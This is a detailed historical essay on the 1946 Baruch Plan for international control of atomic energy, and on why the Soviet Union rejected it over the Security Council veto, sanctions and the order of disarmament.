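# Why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan: veto, sanctions and the order of disarmament

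## The bomb, the United Nations and the first American design for control

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal for the international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to several presidents, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity, in every country, that could lead to an atomic bomb. The United States would eventually give up its own bombs, and a state that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could block. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and leave controls for later. The talks reached deadlock in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

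These were the first international negotiations on the control of atomic energy. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, examined them for the US Congress as a case of diplomats dealing with an unprecedented technology. People who think about artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in them too. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, asks whether the failed plan holds lessons for controlling AI.

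### One country with the bomb

An atomic bomb of the 1940s needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form, or isotope, of uranium, which a factory has to separate from the common form. Plutonium comes from reactors that run on uranium. At the start of 1946 only the United States could make either in quantity. It separated uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. According to Summerscales, the country had "only a handful of warheads" in 1946.

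Those few bombs mattered more as the United States demobilized. By April 1946, according to Wu, the Army had discharged nearly seven million people, and by the end of June about three million remained in all the services. Large numbers of Soviet troops were still in Europe. Officials in Washington saw the bomb as the counterweight to them, and the US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, gives this as the reason the United States would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

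The Soviet government was already working on its own bomb. Its spies had obtained information from inside Los Alamos, and on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a committee to produce a bomb as fast as possible. The work continued throughout the negotiations.

American policy on control began with a declaration issued on 15 November 1945 by Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, his partners in the wartime project. They held that no military defence against atomic weapons would be adequate and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They offered to share basic science with everyone but would withhold industrial know-how until safeguards existed, because a civilian atomic industry required nearly the same knowledge as weapons did. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission to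 work out the safeguards. Creating the commission required Soviet consent, and the first disagreement with Moscow was about which United Nations organ it should answer to.

### How the Security Council voted

The United Nations Charter of June 1945 gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security. Only the Council can order sanctions or military action that bind all members. In 1946 it had eleven seats. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China held five permanently, and the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, elected members to the other six.

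The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early practice, reprints the original voting rule. The Council could decide procedural matters with any seven votes, but all other decisions needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member could therefore block, or veto, a non-procedural proposal even if the other ten members voted for it. The United Nations enlarged the Council to fifteen seats in 1965 and raised the threshold to nine votes, but left the veto as it was.

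A state that was party to a dispute had to abstain when the Security Council voted on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council voted on sanctions or force. A permanent member accused of breaking the peace could therefore veto its own punishment, which mattered a great deal for atomic control.

Members also disagreed about what counted as procedural. On 10 July 1946, when the Council considered an early report from the new atomic commission, the Council's president proposed letting Canada, which had no seat on the Council, take part. Nine members voted in favour and the Soviet Union voted against. The Soviet delegate argued that the matter was not procedural, so his vote should have defeated the proposal. The president declared it adopted and invited the Canadian representative to the table.

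The United States had wanted the veto in 1945 as firmly as the Soviet Union had. When smaller states attacked it at the San Francisco conference, where governments completed the Charter, the American, Soviet, British and Chinese delegations defended it in a joint statement. They argued that the permanent members would bear the main burden of keeping the peace and could not be expected to act, in so serious a matter, on a decision they had not agreed to. Truman's officials also had to consider the Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War, partly from fear that the League would commit American troops to other countries' wars. With a veto, the United States could block any such commitment in the Council. When Baruch proposed in 1946 to suspend the veto for atomic violations, he was asking for an exception to a rule his own government had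 insisted on a year before.

### The bargain in Moscow and the Commission's mandate

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, took the plan for a commission to Moscow in December 1945, where he met Vyacheslav Molotov and Ernest Bevin, the Soviet and British foreign ministers. His draft had the commission report to the General Assembly. The Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members were politically closer to Washington than to Moscow, whereas the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

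According to the US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945), Molotov accepted the commission on 22 December with one change, that it be attached to the Security Council and "work under its direction". The three ministers argued over those words at the Kremlin the next day. The US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record that Byrnes agreed to let the commission report to the Council but not to let the Council direct it. He argued that the commission could only make recommendations and might be unable to act without positive orders from above. Molotov answered that security was the chief aspect of atomic energy, that the Charter made the Council responsible for security, and that he could not explain to anyone why the Council had been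 left out. Bevin said that many people in England wanted the commission to answer to the Assembly alone, but he offered a compromise in which the Council could send it special instructions on security matters.

At that meeting Byrnes also asked for the agreement to include a paragraph under which the commission would work by stages. He had taken it from the November declaration, and the US State Department's editors note that his delegation had added it to the American draft only on 20 December. Molotov called it a new suggestion that he would have to consider. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the United States Delegation at the Moscow Conference*, Stalin told Byrnes at five that afternoon that the Soviet government had accepted nine-tenths of the American proposal and was asking for only one-tenth. The ministers signed at half past three in the morning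 on 27 December. Their text contained both the stages paragraph and a close tie to the Council, the principles that the American and Soviet governments, respectively, would defend for the next two years.

On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, adopted the Moscow text unchanged. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 47 of the 51 members in favour and none against. The new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (from here on, the Commission) consisted of the states on the Security Council plus Canada, which made twelve members in 1946. The Assembly asked it for specific proposals on four subjects:

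- exchange of basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful purposes;
- control of atomic energy, as far as peaceful use required it;
- removal of atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
- safeguards, through inspection and other means, to protect states that kept the rules from states that broke them.

The order of this list settled nothing, and the stages clause settled little more. Under that clause, the Commission's work was to proceed "by separate stages", with the success of each creating the confidence the world needed before the next. The Assembly did not name the stages or decide who would judge when one was complete. Read literally, the clause is about the Commission's own work and does not mention handing over bombs or factories.

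The Commission was tied more closely to the Council than under Bevin's formula. In matters affecting security, the Council was to "issue directions" to the Commission, which was accountable to it on those matters. Byrnes did obtain one small safeguard, that the Council would approve the Commission's rules "as a procedural matter", so the veto did not apply to that decision. No member had a veto inside the Commission, so a majority could adopt a report over Soviet objections, but it had to go to the Council to turn the report into action.

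### Why the American designers distrusted inspection

The United States had helped to create the Commission before it had a plan to propose. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, which gave the technical study to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and generated power. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was the group's physicist and the source of its central idea. The other three came from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented their plan and soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Byrnes published it as a basis for public discussion and expressly not as government policy.

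The popular idea at the time was to have nations promise not to build the bomb and to send inspectors to check that they complied. The consultants started from this idea but unanimously rejected it in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A civilian atomic industry and a bomb programme share most of their steps, since both need mined uranium and plants that produce uranium-235 or plutonium. If nations may run such plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds one has found nothing illegal and must establish what its owners intend to do with the product. Any government that suspects its neighbour of cheating also has a strong motive to start a secret programme itself.

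The consultants also saw practical problems with inspection. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors if a nation ran it. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Foreigners with legal immunities would question citizens of every rank, and the consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They doubted that good scientists would take such a job. Without them, the inspectorate would fall behind the people it was watching and would not know what new processes to look for.

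They wanted to keep inspection, which they called a vital component of any system, and looked for other measures that would make the inspectors' task small enough to carry out.

### What the Authority would own

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether and giving it to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority (the Authority). Nobody could make atomic explosives or power on any scale without uranium, so whoever controlled the uranium would control both.

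The Acheson-Lilienthal Report described the Authority as an owner and operator first and a regulator second. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal from which reactors can make explosive material. It would run the mines and refineries, and its geologists would survey the world for new deposits. The consultants hoped the need for access would shrink as the surveys ruled regions out, but the Authority would keep the right to return to any region. It would build and run all reactors and separation plants that made bomb material, including plants like Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would also research atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb.

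Under the Authority's ownership, any uranium mine or separation plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was for. The consultants thought no country could hide the whole chain from mine to bomb, because it was so large and so much of it was hard to disguise. The Authority's engineers could then do most of the inspection while visiting the reactors it had licensed and advising their operators.

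The design was much less developed for suspected secret plants, where the Authority had no such right of entry. The Authority might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which, if satisfied, might ask the country concerned to admit the inspectors. The consultants offered this as a possibility for further study and did not explain what would follow if the country refused.

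### Dangerous and safe activities

A complete international monopoly would have been simpler to define, but the consultants thought that it would be hard to live under and would lose public support. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore reserved "dangerous" activities for the Authority. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with slight alterations could solve, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. This test covered uranium mining, even though a mine is many steps away from a bomb, as well as enriching uranium, running plutonium reactors and developing explosives.

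The plan left safe activities open to nations and private firms, though some would need a licence. The clearest example was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research. Small research reactors were also considered safe, because even a dozen in one country would not yield enough material for a weapon. The consultants were less certain about large power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, but counted them as safe under some supervision if they burned "denatured" fuel and contained no uranium or thorium that could be used to breed more fissile material. The Authority's own plants would have to produce that fuel and would generate power in the process, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

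The consultants expected that the line would have to move as new discoveries were made, and they thought an agency that could not judge when to move it would not deserve confidence. They left the negotiators to decide whether a change would need the consent of each government, of a United Nations organ such as the Security Council, or only of the Authority's own staff.

### The hope placed in denatured fuel

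Denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium means mixing in another isotope of the same element that makes the material bad for bombs but leaves it usable as fuel. The two isotopes have the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. A country that wanted the explosive back would need an isotope separation plant like the one at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the fuel of one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it. *Time* magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

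Within two weeks of publication, the scientists were correcting that impression. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who had run the bomb project, convened twelve of its experts, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both helped write the original. In a statement that the US State Department released on 9 April 1946, the experts accepted that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But a country that already had such a plant would need only some months, and it would be unwise to count on even a year without being reasonably sure that no such plant existed. They added that denatured material would still explode in some cases, though with much less force.

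Later experience weakened the case for denaturing. In 1962 American weapon designers successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a larger share of the isotope that was meant to make it unsuitable for weapons. The design for control could still work, because the Authority would still own the mines and the production plants. But it had treated large power reactors as safe only because of denaturing. Without denaturing, they would count as dangerous, and the Authority would have to run, or watch very closely, almost all of every country's atomic power industry.

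### Plants spread among countries

The consultants also planned for the Authority's failure. It would have at most token guards, and no army could protect its plants from the country where they stood. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed that the Authority's charter include a plan for distributing mines, factories and stockpiles among nations, so that a strategic balance would hold even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no lasting lead, because its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. Strategic balance would take priority over the need for electricity in deciding which countries received the dangerous plants.

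A seizure would also be impossible to miss. The consultants estimated that a country would then need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war, giving other nations time to prepare. The estimate assumed that stockpiles would be small and kept, as far as practicable, in a form unfit for bombs. It also assumed that the balance already existed, but in 1946 every large plant was in the United States. The consultants acknowledged that other countries had no protection beyond American good intentions or secret programmes of their own. They expected the balance to be established in steps.

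The design's only means of enforcement were warning and balance. The consultants did not mention penalties because, according to the US Department of Energy, they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch later added them.

### Dates

Published accounts disagree on some of the dates. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported from the meeting that the vote on the Commission's first report took place on 30 December 1946. Some histories instead give 31 December, the day the report was due at the Security Council. Wu dates the Soviet test to 23 September 1949, which is the day Truman announced it.

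| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for a United Nations commission on atomic energy |
| 27 December 1945 | The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers sign the Moscow agreement |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the Commission |
| 28 March 1946 | The State Department publishes the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, dated 16 March |
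| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet draft convention |
| 30 December 1946 | The Commission adopts its first report, 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |
| 11 September 1947 | The Commission adopts its second report |
| 17 May 1948 | The Commission adopts its third report and declares a deadlock |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

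## How punishment entered the American plan

On 17 March 1946, the day the Acheson-Lilienthal Report went to Byrnes, Truman asked Baruch to represent the United States on the Commission, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. Baruch, who was 75, served from 6 April 1946 to 4 January 1947, according to the dates printed with Truman's letter accepting his resignation (Truman 1947). His advisers included the investment bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls, none of whom had helped write the report.

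*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about later technologies, says that Baruch adopted the report "with important modifications". The Soviet Union's main objections included the addition of punishment and, with it, the removal of the veto.

The consultants deliberately left enforcement out of their report, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes. They did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, and they thought the subject lay outside their competence. According to Wu's study for the US Congress, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, told them at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One consultant later said it would have been presumptuous for technical advisers to make recommendations on such a political subject. The consultants expected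 a violation to lead to war but did not discuss who would start it, conduct it or coordinate the countries fighting it.

### Whether a warning was enough

The disagreement dates from 5 April, the day before Baruch's term began, when Oppenheimer came to Baruch's home to explain the report. Hancock recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer thought the proposed system entirely incompatible with the Soviet system of the time. Oppenheimer advised making an honourable proposal to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate. He also seemed to Hancock to have great faith that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the agreement.

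Hancock did not share that faith. He wrote that everyone had known in the 1930s that Germany and Japan were rearming, yet the other powers had failed to prepare. He doubted that the United States would have gone to war even if it had received the information officially. He thought Americans would find it even harder to attack a foreign nation with atomic bombs for stepping out of line, and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

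Both men assumed that someone would notice the violation. Baruch answered Hancock's worry by writing the response into the treaty, so that governments would be committed before the crisis came. But the worry applies to that answer too, because the same reluctant public would have to carry out the punishment. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted German armaments, and its signatories did not enforce the restrictions when Hitler broke them.

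At a meeting that spring, Baruch's team proposed sanctions to the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, which unanimously opposed them. As far as Wu could establish, the groups thought sanctions would not work in the political circumstances of the time. Baruch's advisers replied that the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was only a warning device and fell short of a secure system. Lilienthal conceded that it was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable, so a plan could not be faulted for failing to provide it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had promised only "a great measure of security against surprise attack".

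So the two groups largely agreed about what the plan could do, but disagreed about whether a promise of punishment would add anything to it. Punishing a great power might well mean a world war, and whatever the treaty said, each government would have to decide whether to fight. The promise might still deter a government considering a violation if it believed the others would keep their word.

Baruch considered penalties essential and kept pressing Byrnes for them. He understood that they would conflict with the veto, since the ultimate penalty was war. He also thought the American people should know how little protection the warning gave them.

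### Baruch's wish for general disarmament

Early in the discussions, Baruch suggested to Byrnes that the Commission might become a forum for world disarmament, covering every kind of weapon, and Hancock and Eberstadt supported him. Byrnes told him it would be "a serious mistake" to take on other weapons as part of this assignment. Baruch answered that no plan so far proposed gave any guarantee and that only total disarmament would, but Byrnes did not give way. When the Senate's special committee on atomic energy heard of the proposal, one member told Baruch to "stick to his knitting".

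Wu suggests that this defeat pushed Baruch towards penalties. Since he had to confine himself to atomic energy, he may have wanted the atomic agreement to be as secure as possible, and sanctions may have been a substitute for the disarmament plan he could not propose. This is a guess about motive, but some evidence fits it. On 24 May, Baruch wrote to senior military commanders for advice on atomic control and also asked them how war could be outlawed. In his speech of 14 June, he said that a country giving up its "winning weapons" would need a guarantee against biological and gas weapons too, and perhaps against war.

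The guess cannot be the whole explanation. Hancock had doubted the value of a warning since the first conversation with Oppenheimer, and his doubts did not depend on any larger disarmament plan. American officials also believed that the Soviet Union or one of its allies was the most likely violator. The Soviet delegate had often used the veto in the Security Council's first months, and the officials expected Moscow to use it again to escape the consequences of cheating.

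According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch also believed that "America can get what she wants if she insists on it", because it had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. His bargaining position depended on how long that monopoly would last. Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need another one or two decades to build a bomb. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, had estimated in 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years and two months after Baruch's speech.

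### Truman's approval and the commanders' advice

Truman eventually approved both the sanctions and their exemption from the veto, and these were American policy a week before the Commission opened. The US State Department's collection of official papers, *United States policy at the United Nations*, includes a memorandum from Baruch to Truman on the subject and one from Truman to Baruch with a file date of 7 June.

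Baruch had written on 24 May to seven officers: Generals Eisenhower, Spaatz, MacArthur and McNarney, and Admirals Leahy, Nimitz and King. In their replies, Eisenhower, the head of the Army, and Nimitz, the head of the Navy, doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them. Spaatz supported sanctions. He commanded the Army Air Forces, whose bombers were then the only means of delivering an atomic bomb.

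William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, came closest to Baruch's position. He wrote that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make people want to comply, and that a majority of the Security Council must be able to order "automatic and certain punishment". He saw that this meant repealing the veto for this one problem, and he expected agreement to be hard to get. He also opposed any treaty limiting American production of bombs until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection had proved effective in tests.

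But Leahy wanted the United Nations to outlaw the use of atomic bombs in war, except when a majority of the Council authorized their use against a country that had already used them unlawfully. A country could therefore build bombs without penalty, and some countries would have to keep bombs to impose the penalty. Baruch wanted to punish the earlier steps towards a bomb, when the violator might not yet have one.

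Wu found that the officers' views did not enter into the discussions that determined policy, and the dates help to explain why. In the State Department's collection, which runs in roughly chronological order, the letters from Leahy, Nimitz and Eisenhower come after Truman's memorandum of 7 June, so Baruch seems to have received much of his military advice after the president had given him what he wanted.

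Other governments knew less than the American generals did. On 12 June the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, in New York for the Commission's first meeting, cabled his prime minister that the American delegation was keeping Baruch's upcoming statement a close secret (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1946). Evatt hoped the statement would show how far the United States still recommended the "Lilienthal report" as a practical plan. The same day, Baruch briefed the Senate's special committee, whose members appeared to welcome the proposals.

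Truman publicly accepted responsibility for Baruch's proposals. When a reporter asked at a press conference on 20 June whether he had directed Baruch to use the Acheson report, Truman replied that Baruch had stated US policy at the president's direction (Truman Library, 1946).

### What Baruch proposed on 14 June

Baruch's speech to the Commission kept the main structure of the Acheson-Lilienthal design and placed punishment "at the very heart of our present security system". He said that a treaty merely outlawing the bomb would not satisfy the world's peoples, who wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He asked the Commission to set penalties for five violations:

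- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing, or separating, atomic material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or contrary to its terms.

The list covers government conduct ranging from dropping an atomic bomb to running a reactor in breach of its licence. Baruch did not grade the offences or match them to particular penalties. He also did not say whether the fourth offence included turning an inspector away, though it plausibly could, because he demanded free entry and exit for the Authority's staff.

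Baruch said punishment should be "immediate, swift, and sure", but he left its severity to the negotiators, who could choose penalties "of as serious a nature as the nations may wish". He did not mention economic sanctions, blockade or bombing. He also said that the treaty should treat violations as international crimes and that the punishments must be in place before the United States stopped making bombs.

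Baruch also suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals personally responsible, on the principles that the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States were applying at Nuremberg, where an Allied tribunal was trying the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany. This might deter the ministers, generals and scientists whose help a secret programme would need. But the Allies held the Nuremberg defendants because they had conquered Germany. Baruch did not explain how a court would obtain the officials of an undefeated great power, or whether it would try them before or after the United Nations acted against their state.

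Baruch told the Commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He stressed that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected this problem, and he left it in place for every other question before the Security Council. Unlike Leahy, he did not specify what majority should decide instead. He also did not say whether the change required amending the Charter or could be made in the atomic treaty itself.

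### How long the world would have to respond

Baruch justified the change by arguing that time was short: "The bomb does not wait upon debate." American estimates of how much time was available differed both in length and in what they measured.

| Who made the estimate | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consultants | Seizure of the Authority's plants | Enough bombs to be a serious threat | About a year |
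| Baruch, during the policy discussions | A violation of the consultants' plan | Not specified | Three months to a year |
| Baruch, 14 June | A national programme begun from nothing | One bomb | Perhaps several years |
| Baruch, 14 June | Seizure of one of the Authority's plants | One bomb | Possibly 12 months |
| Baruch, 14 June | Seizure after secret preparation | One bomb | Perhaps much less than 12 months |

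Wu could not find where Baruch had obtained the lower figure of three months. Baruch argued that technical progress might shorten even that. In the speech he used a less alarming number, and he conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. The world might therefore have somewhat longer to respond than the time needed to build a first bomb. But a government with one bomb might still threaten the countries preparing to punish it.

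While the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was being drafted, one member of the group described what might happen if a country seized an atomic plant. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, decides to break with the Authority and use the denatured material in a plant on his territory. When the Authority's international staff try to check the plant, he sends soldiers to remove them and seize it. Even with scientists working for him, he needs about a year to produce a bomb. The other countries ask what has happened to the inspectors and get no satisfactory answer. They go to war with conventional weapons and attack the atomic plant first.

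Baruch's proposal would have turned this sequence into a formal four-step procedure. The Authority would detect the violation, some body would rule that it was one of the five offences, the Security Council or another organ would decide on a penalty, and the members would carry it out. Punishment would come in time only if the four steps together took less than the warning time.

Detection would take almost no time in the Ruritanian case, because the expelled staff would report the seizure. A hidden plant is a much harder case, because the violator starts work long before anyone finds it. If the country had secretly prepared equipment before seizing a plant, part of the year the consultants counted on would already have passed when the first warning came.

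Establishing a violation might also take time, even with the soldiers at the gate. Ruritania could say that it was protecting the plant from saboteurs, or that the Authority's manager had broken the terms of the agreement. Disputes about licences would be even less clear. Baruch did not say who would settle such questions, or whether an accused government would have the right to answer before the decision.

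If, for illustration, the finding and the decision took a month each, 12 months' warning would leave the other countries ten months to make the penalty effective. That might be enough to try economic pressure and then assemble an army. Three months' warning would leave them one month. Removing the veto would stop a single great power from blocking the decision, but it would not shorten the time needed to establish the facts or move an army. If Baruch's lowest estimate was right, the members would have needed to agree on the penalty and prepare the forces for it before any violation took place.

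The consultants' plan would spread the plants among countries, so if Ruritania seized those on its territory, its rivals could respond without a vote by seizing those on theirs. But that would end international control and start the arms race that the Authority was meant to prevent.

### Who would supply the force

Baruch did not name any country, army or international force that would carry out a military penalty. The United Nations had no forces of its own. Its founders had expected member states to make troops available to the Security Council through special agreements, but the great powers were still negotiating these agreements in 1946 and never concluded them.

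It was also uncertain which weapons would be used against a violator, as well as who would supply them. While the United States still had its bombs, an atomic attack was at least possible, and Hancock had this in mind when he wondered whether Americans could bring themselves to carry one out. But Baruch proposed that the United States dispose of its bombs once controls and punishments were working, and the consultants had planned no international stockpile to replace them. Once the bombs were gone, the other countries would have had to punish a violator with conventional forces before it acquired atomic weapons. That might be feasible against a small country like Ruritania, but it would be much harder against the Soviet Union.

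After the speech, the American delegation filled in some of the procedure in a memorandum to the Commission, proposing that the Security Council determine the response to serious violations. The memorandum also referred to Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves every state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, against an armed attack. The atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include certain preparations for an atomic attack, so that states could act before a bomb was used. This would have given countries a legal ground for using their own forces, but would not have obliged them to.

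Baruch's staff were still working on the Security Council's role in late summer. According to the US State Department's record of a meeting on 22 August, Hancock asked American military representatives for help. He suggested that they might work out the precise meaning of the clause, adopted seven months earlier, under which the Council was to direct the Commission on security matters.

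## The dispute over the veto

Baruch had asked for one exception to the veto, so that it could not protect states that broke an atomic treaty. In the debate that followed, delegates and newspapers used the word "veto" for three different rights that a great power might have: to block the Authority's daily decisions, such as whether to license a reactor; to block a ruling that a state had broken the treaty; and to block the punishment. A government could reasonably give up one of these rights and keep the others. By the end of 1946 the Soviet Union had accepted some majority voting in the daily work of a control body, but it still insisted on a veto over punishment.

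| Decision | American position in July 1946 | Soviet position in July 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| The control body's daily work | The Authority decides, and no state can block it | The Security Council has the final say, and no independent body may take its place |
| A ruling that a state has broken the treaty | The Authority certifies serious violations to the Council | The Council decides |
| Punishment for a serious violation | The Council decides without a veto | The Council decides, and each permanent member keeps its veto |

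### Evatt's attempt to keep the questions apart

H. V. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, tried to separate these questions at the start. He chaired a six-country sub-committee that included the United States and the Soviet Union. It met five times between 1 and 11 July 1946 and took no votes. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) includes the sub-committee's minutes and working papers.

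In a paper of 8 July, Evatt pointed out that delegates were using "sanctions" to mean two different things. An atomic agency might suspend a licence, impose a fine or withhold the industrial benefits of atomic energy. The Security Council could order a trade boycott or a war, but only after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Most violations of an atomic licence would not meet that test.

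Evatt wanted no veto inside the agency, because a veto would exempt some members from rules that bound everyone else. He expected countries with uranium to refuse to supply it on those terms. But he did not propose changing how the Security Council itself voted. That would have meant amending the Charter, which required the consent of all five permanent members, so the Soviet Union could have blocked the removal of its veto. Under Evatt's scheme, the agency would report a grave breach to the Council, which would act under its existing powers. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home on 11 July that he had distinguished between votes on the Council's own business and votes on the administrative questions an atomic authority would handle.

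Ferdinand Eberstadt, who represented the United States on the sub-committee, praised the paper and saw "tremendous advantages" in avoiding any amendment to the Charter. Gromyko rejected the scheme, although it left the Soviet veto over Council sanctions intact. He said on 11 July that the Soviet Union would not accept an autonomous atomic body in any circumstances, and that dividing sanctions between such a body and the Council was impracticable. He added that there would be no veto problem if the treaty followed the Charter's principles. His objection that day was to the Authority's independence, and he would probably have raised it even if Baruch had never mentioned punishment.

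### The American memorandum of July 1946

The American delegation set out its own answer in a paper dated 12 July, known as Memorandum No. 3. It sorted the decisions under a future treaty into three categories:

- On administrative matters, the Authority's decision would be final.
- Offences too small to threaten the peace might go to a board of review. The Security Council would enforce the board's decisions as procedural matters, free of the veto.
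- Serious offences would go to the Council itself, which would decide on the response without a veto. As examples the Americans gave the five violations in Baruch's speech.

The Americans dealt only briefly with the ruling on guilt. They proposed that the Authority certify a serious violation to the Council, the General Assembly and the states that had signed the treaty, and they described some of the business that followed as "essentially procedural". They also wanted other bodies to accept the Authority's findings unless these were clearly wrong or beyond its powers. The International Court of Justice could advise on what the treaty meant but could never delay the Council. In practice, the Authority's officials would establish that a state was guilty, and the Council would discuss how to respond.

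The Americans justified suspending the veto by arguing that states that signed the treaty would be agreeing, voluntarily and in advance, to outlaw one specific weapon and to punish anyone who broke the ban. The great powers would therefore already be unanimous when they signed. In the American view, the veto was meant for situations that nobody could foresee, and the plan left it in place for those. If a signatory could block enforcement, the Americans argued, only its own conscience would hold it to its promise. They also wanted to prevent a friendly power from using its veto to protect a violator.

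This argument supports the rule better than its application. A government may sincerely agree that anyone who seizes an atomic plant should be punished, yet doubt that other governments will judge honestly whether it has seized one. By signing the treaty, the Soviet Union would have agreed to the list of offences, but it would also have had to let the Authority's staff determine the facts of any future case.

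Article 51, on self-defence, gave the Americans another route to punishment because they defined "armed attack" broadly. Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, had suggested on 8 July that an emergency response might rest on the same article. *The Atom and the Veto* (1946), in the British weekly The Spectator, took this to be the real substance of the proposal. It noted that the Americans had purposely left vague what would happen after a veto in the Council, and concluded that Moscow could now cooperate without abandoning its veto.

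If that reading was right, the United States had little reason to insist on removing the veto, since its allies could lawfully act without the Council. But the broad definition was also dangerous, because each government would decide for itself when a rival's preparations amounted to an attack, and in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs to respond with.

### Gromyko's case for unanimity

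Gromyko answered the memorandum in a closed committee session on 24 July, arguing that the Council already had full power over atomic energy. The Charter did not mention particular weapons because its provisions were general, he said, and atomic energy was plainly a matter of peace and security. *Russia Rejects Plan*, a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, summarizes his view that the Council should make all final decisions.

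He also saw that the Authority would decide which cases reached the Council, because under the American categories it would classify each case as administrative, minor or serious. On the most serious cases, the Council would then vote as it did on procedural matters, without a veto. He concluded that the Authority would be almost independent of the Council in all matters of atomic energy.

Two of Gromyko's objections were legal. The Charter kept the United Nations out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and the Americans proposed to avoid this rule by declaring in the treaty that atomic energy was mainly an international matter. Gromyko replied that sovereignty was the basis of the United Nations, and that violating it might endanger the organization's existence. He also said that the new definition of armed attack would entirely change the meaning of Article 51,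 and that the Americans probably meant to do this by agreement, without amending the Charter.

His main argument was that the United Nations could not act effectively against an aggressor unless the permanent members agreed, because they would supply most of the means for such action. He said it would be "wrong, perhaps fatal" to undermine their unanimity in decisions on peace and security. The Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals as they stood, either in whole or in part.

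The American government had relied on similar reasoning a year earlier. According to a history quoted by Wu, its experts tried for a long time to find a voting rule that would let the Council override at least one permanent member, but the administration would not accept one. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote a history of the postwar arms negotiations, thought Baruch's demand looked to Moscow like an attack on the basis of the postwar settlement.

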